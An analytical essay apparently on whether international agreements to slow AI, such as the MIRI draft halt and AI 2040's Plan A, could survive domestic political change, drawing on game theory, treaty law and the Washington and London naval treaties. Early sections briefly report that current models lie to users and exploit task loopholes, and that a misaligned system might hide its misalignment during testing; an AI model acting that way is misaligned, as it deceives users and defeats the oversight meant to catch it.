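# How Domestic Political Instability Could Derail International AI Safety Agreements

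## What would an agreement to slow AI ask of the governments that sign it?

A slowdown agreement is an international agreement that limits how fast or how far the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) may advance. No government has signed one. Researchers have drafted several, and the most detailed depend on the United States and China following demanding terms, and inspecting each other, for ten years or much longer. In that time, presidents leave office, parties change their minds and whole occupations can disappear. Whether an agreement could survive these changes depends first on what its signatories would have to do.

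### Why delay, and why jointly

The drafters want to slow progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Many AI companies openly say they are trying to build it. One of the fullest proposals for stopping them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned against superintelligence. Its argument starts with how AI is built. Engineers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why the finished system makes a given choice. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite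 their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues conclude that the companies are not on track to solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) before they reach superintelligence, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would plausibly cause human extinction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that he doubts ordinary trial and error will fix misalignment. A capable system that knows it is misaligned may hide the fact until hiding no longer matters, so the worst failures would not show up in testing. In the group's *AI 2040* (2026), he and five co-authors argue that even if alignment succeeds, a tiny group of people, perhaps one person, would control the only army of superintelligences in the world.

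Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks, while most put the chance lower. Some people doubt that superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz (2026) takes the danger seriously but, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, advises people who doubt this to oppose a deal and say so. Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues agree that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, since the early systems doing the research might be neither aligned nor controllable.

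They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement anywhere else, it might take a couple of years for another rival to catch up. These are 2025 figures, and they measure the time a rival needs to reach today's frontier, which is less than the time it needs to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo still wants a joint deal in the end, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress builds on American progress and would slow along with it. If he is right, a country that moves first loses less than the six-month figure suggests.

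### The MIRI draft: a halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues propose stopping the advance of general AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition, be the first members of its Executive Council, and recruit as many other states as they could. AI improves partly through more compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, used to train and run it) and partly through better algorithms, so the coalition would have to restrain both.

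The draft limits training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, so a company could not legally train an equivalent model from scratch at that scale. People could go on using existing models.

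Enforcing such a limit requires knowing where the chips are. Verification, the inspections and technical measures by which each party checks that the others comply, would therefore start with intelligence agencies and police locating existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections on demand and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect start-ups and university laboratories as well as large technology companies. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored sites, at least until engineers build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

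The ban on research will probably strike outsiders as the most extreme part of the agreement, but it is there because better algorithms would weaken the limits on training. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. The two thresholds in the draft are a factor of 100 apart, so after a little more than four years of normal progress, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 10²², and its makers could train it without asking permission. After ten years the saving would be almost 60,000-fold, and governments would have to start monitoring home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

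Governments would outlaw research that leads toward stronger general AI or that would undermine verification, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Banned research is harder to detect than a banned data center, but Scher and colleagues count on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. States would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that mid-sized training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

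States that stay outside would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A state or company that raced ahead anyway would face diplomacy, then sanctions, then whatever other means coalition members had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against breaches of arms-control agreements, which seems to leave open the use of force.

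The halt would last until the conditions for lifting it are met, however long that takes. These include an alignment field with years of proven success and strong controls on misuse, and leaders could add others, such as a solution to unemployment. Meeting them could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also say the political will is missing, and they propose a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

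### Plan A: a slower climb

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its proposal as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the post announcing it, the team wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the same story if the two governments had not acted. The team calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

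Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the deal would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can produce them. Next they trace the existing chips, most of which sit in data centers too large to hide. The team thinks it could find 98.5% of these chips. Each side then moves its chips into licensed data centers, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment is a year or two from being ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add something like 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

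The missing 1.5% matters because the plan assumes that both sides will cheat if they can. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a member of the project estimated that a secret programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The project's modelling suggests that such a programme would have around a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040.

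With monitoring in place, private companies continue to train models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies must publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but customers' conversations with chatbots stay private. This is meant to help firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of top human experts and set very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centers. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the governments can extend this pause indefinitely. If it is solved, they give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launches and keep control of everyday policy.

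The plan would also have governments manage an unprecedented economy. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and nations agree to ration compute through tradable permits to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. Kokotajlo compares the diplomacy to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were in constant contact while their governments spied on each other. He imagines hundreds of officials in each capital on the phone to one another all year round.

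The choice between halting AI development and continuing it under an agreement is partly technical, but it also depends on a guess about politics. The AI Futures Project rejected a full shutdown because it expects an agreement that only prohibits development to become unstable, and the Astral Codex Ten essay likewise identifies the deal's collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Scher and colleagues think that five years, for example, might not be enough to solve alignment, and would rather prepare for a long halt. A halt would require governments to keep the same commitment for an unknown time, while continued development would require them to keep reaching new decisions together, on schedule, as their societies change.

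| What governments must keep doing | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Block runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approve and watch those above 10²² | Hold companies under a shared ceiling; negotiate each rise |
| Chips | Track old and new chips; give inspectors access to data centers | Send new chips only to licensed sites; admit the other side's auditors |
| Research | Ban work toward stronger general AI; question researchers | Make companies publish their AI research |
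| Economy | Absorb losses to industry and markets | Cap growth; support a population mostly without paid work |
| Duration | Open-ended, possibly decades | 2029 to 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
| Other states that must stay in | Makers of chips and chip-making machines; eventually nearly every country | Every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain |

The last row involves the politics of more than two countries. The most important chip factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Their machines come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Joint control of the chip supply implies Chinese auditors in Taiwanese factories, which a government in Taipei would have to defend to its voters. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments answer to voters too.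 The Astral Codex Ten essay therefore seems too quick to treat such control as the easy part on the ground that the relevant companies are in the United States, in China or in client states "kept on very short leashes".

The scenario deliberately treats American politics even more loosely. Other countries follow their interests, but the scenario stipulates that the United States makes only good decisions. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation the policy depends on. The objection is fair regarding adoption, and it applies even more strongly to the years after the signing, when leaders who did not negotiate the deal would have to keep making good decisions.

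The authors do not expect the plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give 5–20% to Plan A "or something like it", while Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. The phrase "or something like it" covers more outcomes, which may explain part of the gap. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare's notice for a podcast interview with him. Even if the deal were made, the project estimates roughly even odds that it would dissolve or badly degrade by 2040.

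### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say such talks help Washington learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for any president to keep talking, but not to accept limits.

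Chinese and US trade negotiators discussed AI again in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and a few days later Trump received Xi in Washington. The summit produced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which could mislead because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, simply says "AI Dialogue". Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

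Some have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". It is unclear whether that exchange took place, but the two countries did reach an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen that month.

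Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that it would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of this caps training runs, counts chips or ends a line of research. A slowdown agreement is still only a proposal, so any judgement of how durable it would be has to rely on how governments have treated similar promises, mainly in arms control.

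The agreement's legal form would also affect how easily a government could leave it. A US president could seek ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, which requires the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. The president could instead make an executive agreement, which doesn't need that vote but which a successor can usually end alone. A country can also leave a ratified treaty early, since most arms-control treaties have a clause that allows withdrawal after a notice period.

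A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040, the year Xi turns 87. Four domestic pressures could break it. The first is an automation shock, a fast loss of jobs or wages in particular occupations or places because machines take over the work. The second is polarization, a widening gap between parties in their policies, their mutual hostility or both. The third is populism, the politics of a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, which could turn voters against the AI companies or the foreign inspectors. The fourth is leadership turnover, the replacement of a leader or governing coalition by election, succession, coup or death.

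## Why can a change inside one country undo a bargain between two?

Job losses, party conflict, populist anger and a change of leader can all damage an agreement by changing who governs a country or what its government can persuade its supporters to accept. The other country may then lose the deal even if it has kept all its promises.

### Two negotiations at once

The standard account is the two-level game, which the political scientist Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, acted reluctant in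 public but privately favoured the stimulus. American officials occasionally asked foreign negotiators to press them harder on oil. Foreign demands gave these factions the extra influence they needed, and the governments carried out nearly every pledge.

Putnam pictures each leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, government agencies, interest groups and party figures. The leader needs a single text that people at both tables will accept, because any change made at home reopens the talks abroad.

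A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements its domestic players would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American coalition will accept any cap on training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, and the Chinese coalition any cap of 10²⁶ or less. Both would accept any cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If an election then brings in an American coalition that refuses any cap below 10²⁷, no cap is acceptable to both countries, even though China's position hasn't changed.

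Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic decision that a government needs in order to endorse or implement a deal. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed, however parliament voted. The idea therefore also applies to countries without free elections. In Japan in 1930, the armed forces had a special say over a naval treaty. In the United States, as Friedman points out, private companies own the AI laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the states influence energy and construction. Any of them could obstruct a slowdown agreement after a president had signed it.

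Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise for advantage, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep the promise but cannot deliver. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Fear of involuntary defection can be enough to stop a deal. In 1985–87 German officials doubted that Ronald Reagan could get a deficit cut through American politics, however sincerely he promised one, and Putnam counts that doubt as a key obstacle to economic coordination. Foreign governments also have trouble telling the two kinds of defection apart, since a leader who wants out of an agreement can falsely blame the legislature.

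A small win-set can help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would need at least 67 votes in the Senate, which gave Panama a reason to concede more. But the talks may fail, or produce terms that the other country's coalition can barely tolerate.

Friedman doubts that American and Chinese win-sets would overlap on Plan A. The plan offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, expects the proposed limits on robots to cause the most trouble. Per-person limits would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer also sees a risk that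 Democrats would demand strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans high ones to create wealth.

Putnam was mostly explaining how governments reach agreements. An agreement that has to work for a decade needs domestic approval, in his broad sense, every time a budget, an inspection or a new ceiling comes up, and the people who give that approval keep changing. Carter's pledge to decontrol oil prices is a small example. He scheduled the last step for October 1981, safely after the 1980 election, but lost that election to Reagan, who removed the remaining controls in January 1981. The pledge survived the change of government because Reagan wanted free oil prices for his own reasons, which put it in the new coalition's win-set too.

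### Promises on behalf of a successor

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because a party cannot guarantee that it or its successors will keep the bargain later, even if everyone is honest. The political scientist James Fearon showed in the 1990s that two states can fail to reach a peaceful settlement they would both prefer, because the state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength. The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, applies this argument to powerful AI, saying that a rising state "cannot bind its future self", so the declining one may prefer to fight while it can. Under Plan A the rising state would be China, whose companies would be catching up. An American president would have to consider what Beijing will want once they have caught up, and a Chinese leader what the next American president will want.

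Fearon argued in 1998 that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they also expect to live with its terms for longer, which gives them a reason to hold out for better ones. A slowdown lasting decades would therefore give states more reason to keep the deal but make it harder to reach.

Leaders can make promises more believable by making them in public. Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who takes a public stand in a crisis and then backs down is punished at home, so foreign governments take public stands more seriously. He called this punishment an audience cost. Later researchers have disputed how often voters impose it. A similar penalty seems to have protected the Bonn deal. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided on oil prices, and the deal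 had no safeguards in case he backed out. Putnam argues that it held because reneging would have done serious political and diplomatic damage.

The domestic audience costs of breaking an agreement fall on the leader who made it. A successor who campaigned against the agreement loses nothing at home by ending it, and might be punished for keeping it. Audience costs can therefore hold a president to a slowdown agreement for four or eight years and then stop working when such a successor takes office.

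### Leaving by the rules

International law makes no allowance for elections. A treaty binds the state, whoever governs it, and the main rules for leaving are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how three of them would apply to a slowdown agreement:

- Article 54 lets a party leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
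- Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision for ending or leaving them. A party cannot withdraw from one unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.
- Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A party can use one as a ground for leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

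A change of government would almost certainly fail the Article 62 test. Hungary made a similar argument in the 1990s, telling the International Court of Justice that the fall of communism, among other changes, had released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The court rejected this in 1997. Mass unemployment caused by AI would be hard to call unforeseen, since people are already drafting agreements with it in mind. Finke thinks the case most likely to pass is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members, but drafters foresee that too.

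In practice a government rarely needs these arguments, because it can use the treaty's withdrawal clause. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a party can leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It has to describe those events and give three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause with six months' notice. Other parties can dispute the reasons. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure from the NPT as legitimate, Finke notes, but North Korea has not returned.

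Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. Members could then respond in time if an outsider began to build one. That notice period is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that two other researchers compared. A US president who gave notice on inauguration day, January 20, would be out of the agreement on May 20.

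American law puts few obstacles in that president's way. The Constitution has no provision for leaving a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, a group of lawmakers led by Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. Thirty-four senators can block the United States from joining a treaty, but even a large majority of the Senate has no established way to stop a president from leaving one.

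An executive agreement is even easier to end, unless Congress has written its terms into law. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, a brief from a group of arms-control experts, notes that the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks combined the two forms, with an executive agreement on offensive weapons alongside the ABM Treaty. In China, the constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate treaties, but in practice the Communist Party leadership decides.

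The law thus does little to stop a determined new government from abandoning an agreement, and there may be little else to stop it. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that members would have no technical means of shutting down each other's AI development. In that case, a great power's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation.

### How expected turnover weakens a deal in advance

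A new government can end an agreement only after it takes office, but the prospect of a new government can harm the agreement much earlier. A small repeated game illustrates this. Its payoffs are invented, so only the pattern of results matters.

Two countries, A and B, decide every year whether to restrain their AI development. If both do, each gets a payoff *R* = 3. If both race, each gets *P* = 1. If A secretly cheats while B complies, A gets a larger one-time payoff, *T*, which covers everything A gains by cheating, including any lasting lead. B then finds out, and both race forever. A values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff this year, so the discount factor *d* is 0.95. Each year there is also a probability *q* that B's government drops the deal for domestic reasons, after which both countries race.

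A can compare each option with simply racing for ever. Restraint earns an extra *R* − *P* this year. It earns the same extra next year only if the deal survives, which has probability 1 − *q*, and A discounts that by *d*. Adding up all the years gives a total of

(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

Cheating earns an extra *T* − *P*, once. A therefore keeps the deal if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

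*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

When *T* is 5, the right-hand side is 0.5, and A keeps restraining itself even if B's government has up to a 47% chance of dropping the deal each year. When *T* is 20, the right-hand side is about 0.89, and that limit falls to about 6%.

| One-off prize for cheating (*T*) | Highest yearly risk of B's exit at which A still complies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
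| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 30 | 2% |
| 41 | 0% |

In this calculation, A cheats today even if B has done nothing wrong, because A expects to lose the deal anyway and would rather take the prize first. If A's own government might also drop the deal, the two risks combine, and at *T* = 20 the deal holds only if each country's yearly risk is no more than about 3%.

Real political risk is also concentrated at particular times. If a yearly exit risk of 6.3% is spread evenly, A complies as long as the prize is no more than about 19. If the same total risk falls on one handover every four years, with a 23% chance of exit each time, the limit is between 17 and 18 in the year before a handover and nearly 21 just after one. An agreement would be weakest in the run-up to an election, while the government that signed it was still in office.

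Even if the prize for reaching superintelligence first is enormous, a slowdown agreement could survive if leaders fear the race enough. If A thinks that racing would be a catastrophe and values it at −20 instead of 1, it would tolerate a 55% yearly risk that B leaves, even with a prize of 20. A leader who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control would also see little prize in getting there first. So a change of government can also break a deal by bringing in people who are less afraid. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that they would have to share with foreigners.

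Inspections help mainly by reducing *T*, because a cheater caught early gains less. Friedman argues that inspections cannot explain why a government should go on accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. They therefore do little about *q*. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful, giving about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection, for humans as well as AIs, will arrive in time. Anyone planning to cheat would then need an excuse for refusing to prove their innocence, so leaders would have less reason to leave out of suspicion. Lie detection would not help against a leader who openly wants to quit, and the reviewer concedes that AI will be of little use for enforcement when the deal begins.

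### Ten years of risk

In *Deal Decline*, a supplement on the AI 2040 site, the AI Futures Project gives its own agreement roughly even odds of failure. Friedman puts the figure at roughly 48% within ten years, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts it at about 50%. The post estimates the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20% and concludes that breakdown is the bigger and more underrated danger.

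If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year. That figure includes failures of every kind, and only some of them would start with a change of government, so it is not an estimate of *q*. Still, at that rate an agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good condition and a 14% chance of lasting thirty, which is discouraging for the open-ended halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

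The yearly risk might fall as inspectors gain experience and officials get used to working together, or rise as chips accumulate and a late breach becomes more rewarding. The project also expects the type of agreement to matter. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that even a well-run full pause, which it calls Plan S, "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". It also quotes the team's advice to prefer Plan S if one thinks the deal would be stable and that advancing AI early in the deal would not help much with safety. All these forecasts rest on judgement.

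The political calendar is easier to predict. An agreement that lasted from 2029 to 2040 would span the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and the congressional midterms of 2030, 2034 and 2038, and another presidential election would follow in November 2040. The two-term limit would require a president who took office in January 2029 to leave by January 2037, so at least one handover is certain. The party in the White House lost it in 2016, 2020 and 2024. If the elections of 2032 and 2036 were the only threats to the agreement, each would need about a 28% chance of ending it to produce the project's 48%.

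The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years to choose its leadership. The next congress, in 2027, would come before the deal, and the 2032 and 2037 congresses would fall within it. The 2032 congress and the American presidential election should take place within weeks of each other, as they did in 2012. In the Plan A scenario, the explosive growth of the early 2030s is under way by then, and by the 2036 election most Americans no longer have paid work.

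## How did Japan's political crisis end the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s?

Britain, the United States and Japan limited their largest warships by treaty from August 1923 to the end of 1936, longer than the eleven years Plan A would take to reach 2040. The limits lapsed because Japan gave notice, after a depression, a nationalist campaign against the treaties and the murder of a prime minister. All four domestic pressures on a slowdown agreement have a counterpart in this case, which makes it a useful test but also makes it hard to tell which of them ended the limits.

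### What the treaties limited

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were expanding their fleets, but Britain and Japan could not afford to continue. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by listing the ships he wanted the navies to scrap. The three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy on February 6, 1922.

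The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It named every capital ship that each navy could keep and set out how to disable the rest within six months. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the text published by the UK Foreign Office, also required governments to tell one another when they laid down replacement ships. There were no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

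The London Naval Treaty of April 22, 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Its first article also put off building replacement battleships until after 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Limit, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
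| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All cruisers, destroyers and submarines (1930) | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of American strength in every important class of warship. Its planners assumed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defenders to win. At 70%, the Americans would be only 43% stronger, but at 60% they would be 67% stronger.

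Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate in Washington, accepted 60% anyway. He had designed Japan's building programme, but he had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. In return he got Article XIX, under which the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

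### A navy split in two

A chapter by the historian Sadao Asada in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) reconstructs the navy's internal quarrel from its own records. Kato Tomosaburo overruled his subordinates but did not persuade them. Kato Kanji (no relation), the delegation's chief naval expert, thought the ratio was both humiliating and dangerous. On the day Japan accepted it, he wept and shouted that "war with America starts now".

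Kato Tomosaburo foresaw more trouble and considered letting civilians serve as navy minister and putting the Naval General Staff, which planned operations, firmly under the minister. He died in August 1923, a week after the treaty took effect, and neither reform happened. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the General Staff, and a new national defence policy that reflected his influence described a clash with the United States as inevitable.

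The treaty also hurt officers' careers. The navy cut its staff, and the class entering its academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Asada notes that three of the young officers in the May 1932 plot that killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi came from the classes these cuts affected most.

Even so, the treaty kept influential supporters. In 1928 a navy committee concluded that it benefited Japan on the whole, because Japan had far less industry than the United States and gained from a fixed limit on American battleships. The same committee insisted on 70% of the American level for cruisers and other smaller warships, so even the treaty's supporters wanted better terms next time.

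### The dispute over command in 1930

Hamaguchi Osachi became prime minister in July 1929 as leader of the Minseito, one of the two main parties. His cabinet promised a smaller military, tighter budgets and a return to the gold standard, as Hattori recounts in *Japan at War and Peace* (2021). A new naval treaty suited all three aims.

An American senator and the Japanese ambassador worked out a compromise in London. Japan would get almost 70% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, and the United States would delay some of its own cruisers so that Japan stayed above 70% until 1936. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, told Hamaguchi that he absolutely opposed it. Hamaguchi told the navy's vice-minister that his decision would stand "though I lose my life itself". Emperor Hirohito urged Hamaguchi to conclude the treaty quickly, and Japan signed.

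The dispute then moved from tonnage to the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces. The chiefs of staff advised him on operations without going through the cabinet, but the constitution did not settle whether this arrangement also covered the size of the navy. Kato's supporters said it did, and that the cabinet had therefore usurped the emperor's command by accepting the limits over the chief of staff's objections. The opposition Seiyukai party took up the charge, and its leader, Inukai, pressed it in parliament.

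With the support of senior statesmen and the public, Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified on October 2, 1930, according to *London Naval Conference* by Japan's National Diet Library. But on July 23 the Supreme Military Council had already told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the treaty beyond 1936.

On November 14 a young right-winger, enraged by the alleged usurpation, shot Hamaguchi. The National Diet Library's *Shooting of Prime Minister HAMAGUCHI Osachi* describes how the Seiyukai demanded that he answer questions in parliament and held up the budget debate until he did. Though his health was declining, he attended. He resigned in April 1931 and died that August.

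### From the depression to the notice

Hamaguchi's government had returned Japan to the gold standard in January 1930, just as world trade was collapsing. Japanese exports fell by almost half in two years, and lower prices for silk and rice ruined many farming families. In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without their government's permission. Inukai became prime minister in December and abandoned the gold standard.

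Early in 1932 members of an ultranationalist group murdered Hamaguchi's former finance minister and the head of the Mitsui conglomerate. On May 15 young naval officers killed Inukai, even though he had attacked the London treaty. Much of the public sympathised with the killers, and the courts gave them light sentences.

No party leader headed a government again until after the Second World War. The next two prime ministers, Saito Makoto and then Okada Keisuke, were retired admirals who had supported naval limits. Saito had led the Japanese delegation at a failed naval conference in Geneva in 1927, and Okada had helped get the 1930 compromise past the admirals. But Osumi Mineo, an ally of Kato Kanji who served both men as navy minister, forced the senior officers associated with the treaties into retirement.

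Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand), the limits would last at least until December 31, 1936, and would end on that date only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan, under Prime Minister Okada, gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor, had approved the step earlier that month, and senior naval officers rejoiced, as the Poverty Bay Herald reported in *To Be Renounced* (1934). Finke's appendix puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than thirteen years old.

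The notice obliged the parties to meet within a year. At the conference, which opened in London in December 1935, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning parity with Britain and the United States. They refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on January 15, 1936. The tonnage limits in both treaties expired at the end of that year.

### Which cause did the most?

Asada attributes the outcome mainly to who controlled the navy. The quarrel began in 1921, eight years before the depression, so economic collapse cannot have started it. Japan's economic troubles had at first helped the treaties. Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, points out that in 1930 governments regarded naval limits as the easiest way to cut spending, which they thought would restore prosperity. By the mid-1930s they had learned that deficit spending, even on warships, could revive growth,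 and it did so fastest in Japan. The depression removed a financial reason for keeping the limits and discredited the party politicians who had defended them.

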